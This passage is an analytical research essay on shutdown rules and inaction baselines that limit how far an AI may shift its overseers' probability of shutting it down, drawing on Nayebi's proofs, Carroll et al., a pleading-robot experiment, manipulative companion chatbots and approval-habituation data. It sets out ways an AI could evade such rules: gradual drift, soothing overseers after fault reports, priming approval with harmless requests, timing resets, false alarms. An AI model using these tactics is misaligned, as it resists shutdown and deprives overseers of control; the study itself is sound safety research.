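The amount of protection depends on the no-op's drift. Suppose control erodes even while the assistant is idle, perhaps because its overseers are forgetting how the system works, so a no-op has a drift of 0.02. Every move with a drift of up to 0.02 then meets C2, and L can be expected to approach 1 after 50 rounds of permitted moves.

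If the no-op has zero drift, C2 lets the assistant take only actions with exactly zero drift, because η can't be negative. But Nayebi introduces the meter by saying that every action short of shutdown nudges it upwards, and on that description C2 would forbid all work.

An assistant could also change what happens when it does nothing. In round 1 it might set up a script that approves routine requests on the overseers' behalf from round 2 onwards. The script has no effect on L in the next round, so C2 allows it. If the script then raises L by 0.02 per round by itself, a no-op in any later round includes that rise, and C2 lets other moves raise L just as fast. This can't happen in Nayebi's formula, where the drift depends only on the current action, but it could in a real deployment.

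### What the proof of bounded loss assumes

Theorem 3 states that if the assistant avoids certain failures, the probability that L ever exceeds λ during T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/(2T)). The proof in the July appendix depends on L being a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value, such as a gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game.

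Nayebi first sets the drift of the no-op to zero, reasoning that nothing changes. Because the noise averages zero, L is not expected to rise after a no-op. Under C2, no permitted move does worse than a no-op, so the same holds for every permitted move. Nayebi then assumes that L starts at 0, notes that it can't change by more than 1 in a round, and applies the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a standard bound on how likely such a quantity is to rise far above its starting value.

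For λ = 0.9, an almost complete loss of control, the bound gives:

| Rounds | Upper limit on the probability that L exceeds 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.960 |
| 100 | 0.996 |
| 1,000 | 0.9996 |

Nayebi describes the probability of losing control as strictly bounded away from 1. That is true for any fixed number of rounds, but an upper bound of 0.996 still allows loss of control to be almost certain. Even with one round and λ = 1, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.61, so it can never show that loss of control is unlikely.

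Much of the weakness comes from allowing L to jump from 0 to 1 in a single round. If designers could guarantee that L never moved by more than 0.05 per round, the same inequality would give about 0.20 for 100 rounds, but 0.85 for 1,000.

A tighter limit on each move would not repair the model, because its assumptions conflict. L can't fall below 0, so if it starts there and is never expected to rise, it must stay at exactly 0. Any noise would sometimes push it below 0, because the formula caps L at 1 but sets no floor. Adding a floor makes L rise on average, so it is no longer a supermartingale, even when the assistant does nothing. For example, if the noise is +0.01 or −0.01 with equal probability, L goes from 0 to either 0.01 or 0, an average of 0.005. After 100 such rounds with an idle assistant, L averages about 0.075.

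The proof also assumes C2, which it needs to establish. The theorem counts three failures, which are acting without approval, lying and taking a high-impact step. None of these refers to L, and none of the five utilities rewards a low L. Nayebi confirms in the revised version that L is only a mathematical device for the proof. An assistant could therefore avoid every listed failure while its honest, approved work gradually made its overseers depend on it.

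### Errors over many rounds

Another part of Theorem 3 allows for an assistant that has learned its utilities imperfectly and doesn't plan perfectly. It limits the probability of at least one failure in T rounds to

ε × C × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)),

where ε combines the two kinds of error, C depends on the weights, and γ is the discount factor for future rewards. The proof requires the cost of each failure to outweigh anything the assistant might gain in later rounds. According to the July appendix, the weights can achieve this for γ up to 1/3 at most, and higher values require clipping the rewards.

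The ranking of the weights makes this limit stricter. The safety margin for U₄ is less than its weight, α₄. The possible gain in later rounds is 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights (with the task weight multiplied by B), and Nayebi's conditions make that sum greater than 4.5α₄. The margin can exceed the gain only if 9γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, so γ must be below 0.1, which means the assistant must value a reward in the next round at less than a tenth of an immediate one. Over ten rounds, the sum in brackets multiplies the error by more than 1.1 billion. Nayebi doesn't work out the bound for clipped rewards.

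The theorem's guarantee of human benefit over many rounds is just as narrow. It requires the expected task reward in every failure-free round to be at least B, the maximum, and at that reward the formula allows no error.

### The stated limits

Nayebi listed several limits in July 2025. The available tests for honesty and low impact worked for chats of about 4,000 tokens, but an agent that uses tools for several hours would need richer training data. The gaps between the weights were fixed in advance, though he thought they should widen when the assistant becomes less certain or gives more weight to the future. U₄ had yet to be extended to robots and code generation, where the possible actions are continuous or too numerous to list.

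He also proved that no general procedure can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the conditions. This matters if an attacker rewrites the assistant's utilities. Checks over a limited number of steps are still feasible, so he recommends repeating them. Repeated short checks could still miss slow changes in p if each started from the overseers' current opinion.

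Nayebi's claims about practical use have become more cautious. In the first abstract, Nayebi called the design the "first implementable framework" for corrigibility, but by November 2025 had changed this to the "first complete formal solution" in the off-switch game. In the workshop version, Nayebi adds that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models and that researchers still need to develop ways of learning the utilities, and suggests that separate monitors could estimate the inaction baseline.

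## What changes when the thing being influenced is a person's judgement?

Nayebi's guarantee of human benefit assumes that people judge well. Unlike the vases and conveyor belts in the gridworlds, overseers can learn, and they should change their minds about an AI when it works well or badly. A baseline therefore has to allow for learning while still detecting improper influence. Researchers who study changing preferences face the same problem. In experiments where people stop, approve or interrupt machines, a single plea can change their decision within seconds. Approval habits shift over hundreds of sessions, each time by an amount far too small for a per-step tolerance to catch.

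### Preferences that an AI can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which of a person's preferences an AI should satisfy when the AI can change them. Standard models of step-by-step decisions use one reward function that never changes. Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and give each state its own reward function. The AI's actions can move the person between states, so the person may score the same action differently before and after the move.

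In their main example, an AI can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural outlook. Bob scores being shown the theories at −100 when he has his natural outlook and at +100 when he is a conspiracy theorist. If the natural Bob scores doing nothing at 0, the AI's best choice over 20 steps depends on which version of Bob's scores are used.

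| Whose preferences score each step | Total for 20 exposures | Best choice for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at that step, starting from his natural outlook | −100 + 19 × 100 = 1,800 | Convert him and keep him converted |
| Bob's at the start, with his natural outlook | 20 × −100 = −2,000 | Leave him alone |
| Bob's at the start, when he is already a conspiracy theorist | 20 × 100 = 2,000 | Keep him converted |

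When exposures are scored by Bob's current preferences, the second offsets the loss from the first and every later one is a gain, so any AI that plans more than two steps ahead will convert him.

Scoring by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts with his natural outlook, but traps him if he starts out converted. If the converted Bob happened to return to his natural outlook, the AI would convert him again, because it would still be scoring by his old preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob for his preferences again periodically might not free him, since a Bob who is still converted would ask to stay that way.

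Serving a person's initial preferences doesn't always keep them as they are, either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but once he became a poet he would dislike the life and score it at −10 per step. An AI that serves his initial ambition motivates him to become a poet and keeps him one.

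A third option is to forecast how the person's preferences would have changed if the AI had done nothing, and to score each step by those forecast preferences. This allows for people who grow out of an opinion on their own. But it gives the AI no credit for helping someone reach a better outlook than they would have reached alone. It also doesn't help Derek, who would still long to be a poet if the AI had done nothing.

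Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives and found that each either risked undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. Scoring everything by the person's final preferences constrains the AI least, because converting Bob then raises its score even in a one-step episode. Shortening the AI's planning horizon doesn't reliably help. An AI that plans only two steps ahead gains nothing by converting Bob, but one that plans a single step ahead will always choose clickbait, which pleases users now and reduces their trust later.

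### From preferences to shutdown decisions

Three of these objectives resemble baselines for p.

| Whose preferences count | Closest baseline for p | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| The person's current ones | Rolling baselines | Each change becomes part of the standard as soon as it happens |
| The person's initial ones | Starting-state baseline | An early opinion keeps its authority after the person has reason to drop it |
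| Those the person would have had without the AI | Initial inaction baseline | The standard leaves out anything the person learns from the AI |

Lock-in has a direct equivalent for overseers who began with too much trust. If they start at p = 0.05 because a salesman oversold the system, an initial-state baseline penalises the AI for every honest report that makes them more careful.

The resemblance is limited because Carroll and colleagues were choosing whose evaluation an AI should maximise, whereas a shutdown rule measures how far p has moved. Scoring by current preferences gives the AI 1,800 points for converting Bob. A rolling baseline adds no reward for a change in p, so any gain has to come from the task reward. In Derek's case, scoring by his initial preferences rewards the AI for changing him, while a starting-state baseline on his cognitive state would penalise the change.

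Another of the eight objectives comes closer to a shutdown rule. It lets the AI serve the person's current preferences, but only if the person's cognitive states evolve exactly as they would have if the AI had done nothing. This is an initial inaction baseline with zero tolerance, and in most of the examples the only policy it allowed was to do nothing. Because it compares whole probability distributions rather than averages, it would detect a plan in which the AI tries to change its overseers' minds only when an audit has alarmed them.

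Carroll and colleagues also proposed a test that a policy passes if every reward function the person might come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction. This doesn't require measuring displacement. Overseers would probably welcome an accurate fault report both before and after hearing it, and those who understood the fault would object to a misleading reassurance. But applying the test requires knowing what each version of the overseers would want, which p doesn't record. The test is also strict. In Bob's example, the natural Bob vetoes every exposure, so only inaction passes.

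The mathematics doesn't determine which influence is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that the AI's influence on Bob can look desirable if the same numbers are given a different story. For example, the numbers might also describe an AI that introduces a reluctant beginner to exercise.

### Overseers who learn from the AI's work

A simple model of learning shows how much p, the probability of a shutdown, can properly change. Suppose the overseers think there is a 0.30 chance that the AI has a serious fault and would order a shutdown with the same probability. A faulty system completes a task cleanly nine times out of ten, and a sound one always does. If every task goes well, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the following values.

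| Clean tasks so far | p |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.278 |
| 3 | 0.238 |
| 10 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.05 |

After 20 clean tasks, p is half its value at the end of the drift case, even though nobody has misled anyone. A fixed baseline with a tolerance of 0.05 rules out the third task, while a rolling baseline with a tolerance of 0.02 rules out the first, because that task lowers p by 0.022. Raising the rolling baseline's tolerance to 0.03 would allow all 20 tasks, but it would also allow ten misleading reports to lower p from 0.30 to zero.

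If the AI fails a task, the overseers can be certain that it is faulty, because in this model a sound system never fails. Their p should jump to 1, but under both fixed baselines the jump would count as influence for the AI to undo.

The initial inaction baseline stays at 0.30 however long the episode lasts, because an idle AI gives its overseers no evidence about the quality of its work. The rule's standard should be the value p would have if the overseers accurately understood what the AI has done.

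### A plea from a robot

The most direct evidence on influence over a switch-off decision comes from a laboratory experiment in Germany. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes planning a week and playing a question game with a small humanoid robot called Nao. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot begged about half of them, chosen at random, not to switch it off and said it was scared.

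| | Left the robot on | Tried to switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Robot objected | 13 of 43 (30%) | 30 of 43 (70%) |
| Robot stayed silent | 1 of 42 (2%) | 41 of 42 (98%) |

The plea lowered the share of people who tried to switch the robot off by 28 percentage points. Those who went ahead also hesitated longer, an average of 10.0 seconds compared with 4.7. Some who left it on felt sorry for the robot or didn't want to act against its will, while others were curious about what it would do next or afraid of making a mistake.

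If p had fallen by 0.28 in one step, every baseline in this comparison would have detected the drop, and it would have exceeded every tolerance considered so far. The groups were small, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 42 percentage points. The participants also had no responsibility for the robot and no reason to think it dangerous, so leaving it on had no downside for them. Engineers who suspected a fault would have more reason to ignore a plea.

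Horstmann and colleagues also varied the robot's manner, so that it joked and talked about itself with half the participants and kept to the task with the rest. The friendly manner had no significant effect on whether people switched the robot off. When the robot objected, people who had met the task-focused version hesitated longest, at 14.4 seconds compared with 6.2 for those who had met the friendly version. They suggest that an emotional plea clashed with the impression the task-focused group had already formed. The effect of a single action can therefore depend on earlier interactions, which makes it harder to forecast.

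A robot may influence people's shutdown decisions without pleading. *It was Tragic* (2025) reports that people interpreted a robot's standard turn-off action in dramatically negative terms. Even if a designer chose that movement for mechanical reasons, seeing it might make people reluctant to turn the robot off again.

### Chatbots that delay a goodbye

Commercial chatbots already try to influence a smaller decision than shutdown, the user's choice to end a chat. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sent 200 farewells to each of six companion apps, each after four exchanges. Five of the apps responded with emotional manipulation to 374 of their 1,000 farewells, for example by suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or that the chatbot would suffer. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

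They then tested the effect on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and said goodbye. After a plain farewell from the chatbot, people sent another 0.23 messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. Five manipulative replies raised this to 0.93–3.60 messages and 42–98 seconds. The most effective reply hinted that the chatbot had one more thing to say.

Most of these people had not changed their minds. De Freitas and colleagues coded 250 conversations in which the user sent at least one more message, and in 75.4% of them the user repeated that they were leaving. The replies worked mainly by delaying people. The timing of the comparison therefore matters for a rule on p. If p dropped right after the chatbot's reply, it could be back at its baseline by the end of the episode, and a single check at that point might miss the drop. Ninety-eight seconds make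 little difference to a chat, but an agent with access to a company's servers can do a lot in that time.

### Persuasion by conversation

Larger experiments have measured how much an AI can change people's opinions over a whole conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Some of the humans were elite debaters who had researched the issues and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat on a neutral subject, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

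The AI's advantage over human debaters seems to come from volume. AI systems wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to roughly human length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over debaters who had trained against it fell from 4.1 points to zero.

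Partners who made more claims tended to be more persuasive, and the association was about as strong for inaccurate claims as for accurate ones. People could hardly tell which partners had given them false information. The link between claims and persuasion is a correlation, but it suggests that large numbers of selective truths, which Nayebi's honesty requirement permits, could be persuasive.

The effect extended to behaviour. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. None of the experiments involved a decision about shutting down an AI. Overseers who know that the AI has a stake in their decision might be harder to persuade than strangers in a paid survey.

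### Persuasion fades unless the AI renews it

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants in the policy experiments for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months.

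Fading changes the arithmetic of a rolling baseline. If an AI lowers p once and then stops, p drifts back towards its old value by itself, and the stepwise inaction baseline includes that recovery. To keep p low, the AI has to push again, and each push counts as a new deviation. If each push has size ε and a share f of the accumulated effect fades between pushes, the total effect can't exceed

ε / f.

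At that point, each new push only replaces what has faded since the last one. An effect that falls from 12.9 to 1.9 over ten months at a constant percentage rate loses about 17% of what remains each month. The next table applies that rate to an AI that starts at p = 0.30 and lowers p by 0.02, the full tolerance, with each push.

| Interval between pushes | Share that fades in between | Result |
|---|---|---|
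| One month | 17% | p never falls below about 0.19 |
| One week | 4.3% | p reaches zero after 24 weeks |
| One day | 0.6% | p reaches zero after 16 days |

Without fading, 15 pushes would be enough in every row. Fading therefore protects overseers who rarely hear from the AI but hardly helps those who work with it every day. The real fading was probably faster at first and slower later, and repeated pushes might lose their force, so the table shows the scale only roughly.

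### Slow changes in approval

In large-scale usage data from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, more experienced users more often let the agent run without any manual approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40% (Anthropic, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026).

A rise of 20 percentage points spread evenly over 700 sessions is about 0.0003 per session. If p changed at that rate, the change in each session would be about a seventieth of a 0.02 tolerance, so a rolling baseline would never detect the rise. A fixed baseline with a tolerance of 0.05 would detect it after about 175 sessions.

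But approving every action is only one form of oversight. The same users interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop checking each step and instead watch for trouble. An evaluator who estimated p from approvals would conclude that these overseers had become less willing to stop the agent, while one who used interruptions would conclude the opposite. Neither figure is p itself, and many interruptions only supply missing information, while some come from users who already have enough help.

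We also can't tell from these figures what caused the change. Manual approval is the default, so part of the rise may come from users who always wanted more automation but took a while to change the setting. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is consistent with warranted trust in the agent, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

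A later experiment points to habit, a less welcome cause. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or rejected the agent's commands. Partway through, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

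The agent only asked for permission many times, without arguing for the dangerous command or flattering anyone. Each request lowered the chance of a refusal by about 0.0024 on average. An AI could exploit this by asking permission for 50 harmless commands before a risky one, and every request would pass a per-step tolerance of 0.02. Requiring the AI to ask for approval more often could make the problem worse.

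Anthropic published the test to support replacing manual approval with its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. But real users behave similarly, approving 97% of permission requests. They reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they apparently still exercise judgement when the question seems worth their attention.

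### Drift that the AI causes and ordinary growth

Researchers need a comparison group that uses a different AI for the same length of time to find out how much of a slow change comes from an AI's conduct. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for emotional attachment in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of the same language model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

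Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when conversations ended, on a 100-point scale. Their sadness rose by 1.92 points a week across all versions. It rose faster with warmer versions, by an extra 0.61 points a week for each unit of warmth on a scale from −1 to +1. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may not have been a steady drift. The ratings also don't show whether participants would refuse to end a conversation.

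Some changes appeared only after repeated contact. Among people who had talked to the model for four weeks, those with a warm version scored 4.93 points higher than those with a cold one on the belief that AI systems are really conscious. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had a single conversation and answered questions a month later, a warmer model had no detectable effect on this belief. A test that examines one conversation at a time could miss this kind of influence.

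The design by Kirk and colleagues also shows that what counts as ordinary growth depends on the comparison. For a moderately warm model, at +0.5 on the scale, sadness rose by roughly 2.2 points a week. Compared with an AI that never says anything, all 2.2 points count as the AI's influence, because without conversations there would be nothing to miss. Compared with the unmodified model, only about 0.3 points count as its influence. Both inaction baselines for p make the first kind of comparison, so they count both the trust that any competent and honest AI would earn and whatever this particular AI adds by charm as influence.

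## Can a combined baseline avoid both faults?

A rolling baseline lets an AI shift its overseers' decision a little at a time, and a fixed baseline rewards it for calming them after bad news. Combining the two baselines can fix either fault. Krakovna published three combinations in 2020. The others, including a cap on gross influence and a baseline that restarts after an independent briefing, are new to this comparison and use invented numbers. Only one combination handles all four test cases (the slow drift, the fault report, the outside audit and the false reassurance), and it does so by letting the AI push its overseers towards shutdown without limit.

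### Restarting at each task reward

Krakovna, posting as Vika, proposed a modified initial inaction baseline for tasks where designers can't use the task reward to discourage harmful offsetting. Each time the AI receives a task reward, the imagined inaction restarts from the current state. In Vase, the agent gets its reward when it takes the vase off the belt. The baseline then becomes a world with the vase off the belt, so the agent no longer gains by putting it back. The method needs a sparse task reward, given only for achieving the task and not for progress towards it.

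Krakovna corrected a newsletter summary that described the new baseline as the last rewarded state, because that state is only the starting point for forecasting what would happen if the AI did nothing. If designers instead fixed the baseline at the value of p in that state, every later change from outside would count as a deviation, and the AI would again gain by persuading its overseers against shutdown after an audit.

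Suppose the AI in the running case receives a task reward after step 10, which restarts the baseline. If it reports the overwritten backups at step 5 and leaves its overseers alone, it loses 0.30 at each of six steps, or 1.80 in total, before their alarm becomes part of the baseline. Soothing them at step 6 cuts that total to 0.30, a saving of 1.50, compared with 4.50 under the ordinary initial inaction baseline. Soothing them after the restart would add 3.00 to the penalty. But the AI still gains by soothing them right after the report, and if it succeeds, their mistaken calm becomes the new baseline.

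The restart also weakens the incentive to correct the false reassurance. Correcting it at step 8 lowers the penalty by 0.60 instead of 2.60, and if the AI notices its mistake only at step 11, correcting it raises the penalty by 2.00. Rewards may well arrive while overseers are falsely reassured, because they are more likely to accept work they think has passed every safety test.

With a tolerance of 0.05, the AI can lower p by 0.05 before the reward and another 0.05 after it. If it receives a reward every four steps, all 20 small pushes pass. An AI that can split one delivery into five can therefore loosen the limit on its own influence.

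The restart helps most with audits of the AI's own work, because the ordinary initial inaction baseline counts the overseers' alarm about the AI's code as the AI's influence. If the AI delivered the code at step 8 and received its reward then, the restarted forecast includes both the code and the audit. The audit raises the baseline to 0.70, so calming the overseers adds 4.00 to the penalty instead of removing 4.00.

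Krakovna noted that designers would still need inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode. In the monthly-review example, if a reward arrives after week 10, p is by then 0.08 lower than it would have been with weekly reviews. The restart makes the monthly schedule part of the baseline, so without a rollout, the other 0.07 of the effect never counts. A rollout to week 20 at the restart would capture the full 0.15.

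### Baselines that depend only on the present state

Standard reinforcement learning assumes the Markov property, which here means that the evaluator can calculate the penalty without knowing how the AI reached its current state. The initial inaction baseline lacks this property because it also depends on how many steps have passed. Krakovna suggested two ways to restore it.

One combined baseline is a single state that the evaluator picks at random from the forecast of inaction and uses for the whole episode. The choice of state makes no difference in the drift, fault-report and correction cases, because p would have stayed at 0.30 if the AI had done nothing. In the audit case it does matter. If the evaluator picks one of steps 1 to 20 with equal probability, there is a 9 in 20 chance that the step comes before the audit. The baseline is then 0.30, and the AI saves 4.00 by reassuring its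 overseers. Otherwise the baseline is 0.70 from the beginning, which gives the AI a reason to alarm its overseers before anyone has found a problem.

Krakovna concluded that a Markovian version of the initial inaction baseline could avoid interference if the task reward was well specified. The audit case shows that the sampled version doesn't always avoid it. Interference should also occur in Sushi whenever the sampled state comes from before the person has eaten.

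In the other version, the evaluator calculates one penalty at the start by comparing a forecast of the AI's plan with a forecast of inaction. In a comment, Krakovna described choosing a random number N, running both forecasts for N steps and comparing the results. If N is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 20 and the same outside events occur in both forecasts, the expected penalty is one twentieth of the total under the ordinary initial inaction baseline. The AI therefore prefers the same plans as before, and soothing still saves 0.225.

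A tolerance on this average limits early influence more than late influence. With a tolerance of 0.05, an AI can make five small pushes if it starts at step 1, but if it waits until the last 13 steps, it can make 13 and lower p to 0.17.

This version also needs a model of everything the AI might do, not just of what follows inaction. The AI also has to stick to its plan. If it chooses again at step 6, it can't change a penalty the evaluator has already calculated, so it has no reason under the rule to leave its overseers alone.

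### A cap on gross influence

Designers could keep the stepwise inaction baseline and add up all the deviations. Suppose the rule excludes any action that would move p by more than 0.02 in one step or take the AI's gross influence over the episode above 0.05. With inaction rollouts to the end of the episode, the signed deviations add up to the AI's net effect on the final p. The net effect can't be larger than the sum of their sizes, so

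net influence ≤ gross influence ≤ 0.05.

In the drift case, five pushes pass and the sixth fails, as under a fixed baseline. But soothing the overseers never restores any of the allowance. After the fault report, a message that lowered p from 0.60 to 0.30 would fail both tests. Splitting it into smaller messages would not help, because together they could lower p by at most 0.05.

The rule would also exclude the fault report if the AI could foresee the report's effect. If the AI underestimated the effect and sent the report, it would use six times its allowance. For the rest of the episode, it could then take only actions that don't affect p. This would prevent it from soothing its overseers, but also from telling them about a second fault.

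Small mistakes cause the same difficulty. Suppose the AI sends five reports that are each a little too favourable, p falls to 0.25, and the AI then notices its error. A correction would return p to 0.30, which a fixed baseline would reward, but the AI has used its whole allowance, so the rule excludes the correction. To ensure the AI could always undo its influence, designers would have to reserve half of the cap for corrections. They would then need a way to recognise a correction, because they couldn't distinguish one from soothing by p alone.

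Measurement errors also use up the allowance, because errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. If the errors in the evaluator's estimates of each deviation are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.005, their average size is about 0.004. An AI whose messages had no effect would then appear to reach the cap after about 13 steps.

### Restarting after independent information

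Another possibility is to restart the initial inaction baseline only when overseers learn about the AI's conduct from a source other than the AI. For example, if a second team inspected the AI's work and briefed the overseers, the forecast of inaction would restart from what the overseers believed after the briefing.

If the briefing comes after step 10, the penalties before it are the same as with a task reward at that point. Soothing the overseers after the fault report reduces the penalties by 1.50, and correcting the false reassurance reduces them by 0.60. The briefing and the task reward differ in the value of p that enters the baseline. A task reward can arrive while the overseers are wrongly calm, but a good briefing tells them that the fault is real, so p returns to 0.60 before the restart.

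Designers could remove the reward for soothing overseers by having engineers check every fault report immediately. If the engineers confirm the fault before step 6, the baseline restarts at 0.60. The AI then receives a total penalty of 0.30 for leaving the overseers alone and 4.80 for soothing them.

The briefings also let justified trust grow. In the earlier model of learning, a fixed baseline with a tolerance of 0.05 excludes the third clean task. If inspectors confirm the first two results, the baseline moves to 0.258 and the AI can do two more tasks. After another briefing, it can do three more. Designers would therefore need frequent inspections at first and fewer later.

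All this depends on an independent briefing. If the second team works from the AI's summary of a log the AI misread, the team repeats the mistake, and the baseline restarts at p = 0.10 with outside approval. An AI could also choose which records to keep or suggest a convenient time for the inspection. To decide whether a briefing was independent, designers would have to answer another counterfactual question about what the inspectors would have found without the AI's help.

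### Counting only reductions

Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown requests and limits the ban on preventing them to specified circumstances. His paper concentrates on circumstances in which the AI's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Benavoli and colleagues keep both bans. In their model, if the human has not given a shutdown instruction, causing a shutdown must always rank below complying.

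A rule that penalized only reductions in p would apply Thorstad's more permissive requirement to every situation. In the side-effect research, an agent with the decrease-only penalty of Turner and colleagues disabled its off switch. A decrease-only rule on p would reverse that result, because avoiding a shutdown request lowers p and would therefore be penalized.

With the stepwise inaction baseline, the AI can report the fault and correct the false reassurance without penalty. It is still penalized for soothing its overseers or talking them out of a shutdown after the audit. The drift remains, since each of the 20 pushes is within the tolerance of 0.02. Adding a cap of 0.05 on the sum of all reductions stops the drift after five pushes. The AI can still correct its five slanted reports after using up the cap, so this also solves the problem with corrections.

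When the penalty counts only reductions in p from the initial inaction baseline, a vague correction no longer has an advantage over a full one. If the AI fully explains the misread log and p rises to 0.45 or 0.55, its total penalty is 1.00, the same as if p had returned to 0.30. But after a fault report has raised p to 0.60, the AI can also soothe the overseers until p is back at 0.30 without penalty, so this version needs the stepwise inaction baseline as well.

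However, this rule lets the AI raise p as much as it likes. If shutting down is worth 20 points to the AI, it can provoke a shutdown order, and this will not count as influence under the rule. Overseers would lose the AI's work and might spend days looking for a fault that didn't exist.

False alarms can even make a later shutdown less likely. Suppose the AI raises three, and the overseers investigate each one and find nothing. They begin to ignore its warnings, and p settles at 0.20. Without long rollouts, the stepwise measure shows no reduction, because each alarm raised p, and p fell while the AI was doing nothing. If the AI tried to retract a false alarm immediately, the retraction would count as a reduction of 0.30 and the cap would exclude it.

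The cap on reductions also excludes the third clean task, unless designers combine it with independent briefings.

The next table gives the results for each rule. The drift column shows how far the AI can lower p from 0.30 by small pushes, with a tolerance of 0.05 unless the rule gives another limit. "Saves" and "adds" refer to changes in the AI's total penalty before it is multiplied by β.

| Rule | Origin | Drift | Soothing after the fault report | Talking overseers down after the audit | Correcting the false reassurance |
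|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial inaction, restarted at a task reward after step 10 | Published | 0.10 | Saves 1.50 | Adds 4.00 | Saves 0.60 |
| Initial inaction, one sampled state | Published | 0.05 | Saves 4.50 | Saves or adds 4.00, depending on the sample | Saves 2.60 |
| One comparison of whole plans, at a random step | Published | 0.05 early, 0.13 late | Saves 0.225 | Adds 0.20 | Saves 0.13 |
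| Step limit of 0.02 and gross cap of 0.05 | Worked out here | 0.05 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Initial inaction, restarted at an independent briefing after step 10 | Worked out here | 0.05 before the briefing | Saves 1.50, or adds 4.50 after an immediate check | Adds 4.00 | Saves 0.60 |
| Reductions only, step limit of 0.02 | Worked out here | 0.20 | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed |
| Reductions only, step limit of 0.02 and cap of 0.05 | Worked out here | 0.05 | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed |

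### Where an episode starts

These fixed baselines and caps all start with the episode, so each new episode resets them, just as weekly episodes turned a fixed baseline into a rolling one. An AI that can finish early or suggest a new session can decide when they reset.

In reinforcement learning, a forecast of inaction can naturally begin at the start of the episode, but an assistant that works with the same people for months has no such obvious starting point. Suppose p was 0.30 when a company deployed an assistant in January, 0.20 when a new manager joined in June, 0.15 after a model update in September and 0.10 today. If p would not have changed without the AI, the deviation is 0.20 measured from January, 0.10 from June and 0.05 from September. With a tolerance of 0.05, the AI has broken the rule if the designers measure from January or June, but not if they measure from September.

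Starting the comparison early also causes a problem. If we compare the roads with a world in which other drivers never left their garages, every car has an impact on us, because we could drive at 120 mph on empty roads. If the comparison starts a moment ago instead, another driver's inaction means falling asleep at the wheel. Similarly, a forecast that starts in January counts months of ordinary cooperation as influence, while one that starts a moment ago omits them.

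Designers could carry the baseline or the running total over from one session to the next. But a total that never resets would eventually stop an assistant from doing any work that affected its overseers' opinion. Designers would therefore need some event to trigger a reset, and an independent briefing is harder for the AI to arrange than the end of a session.

### Can the AI change its own baseline?

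Armstrong's robot with the blue and red buttons does this by restricting itself. Suppose the blue button is worth 2, the red one is worth 1, and rewards are multiplied by 0.9 at each step. Walking directly to the blue button earns 0.86 after discounting but incurs 0.50 in penalties, because the robot passes close to the red one. If it first blocks itself from moving south for 31 turns, it incurs a single penalty of 0.45 and then makes the same walk without further penalties. Its total rises from 0.36 to 0.41.

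Armstrong called this time-inconsistency, because the robot has an incentive to limit its own later choices. The result depends on the discount factor. With 0.99 instead of 0.9, the robot would lose 0.22 from the block but only 0.08 from the direct walk, so it would leave itself free to move.

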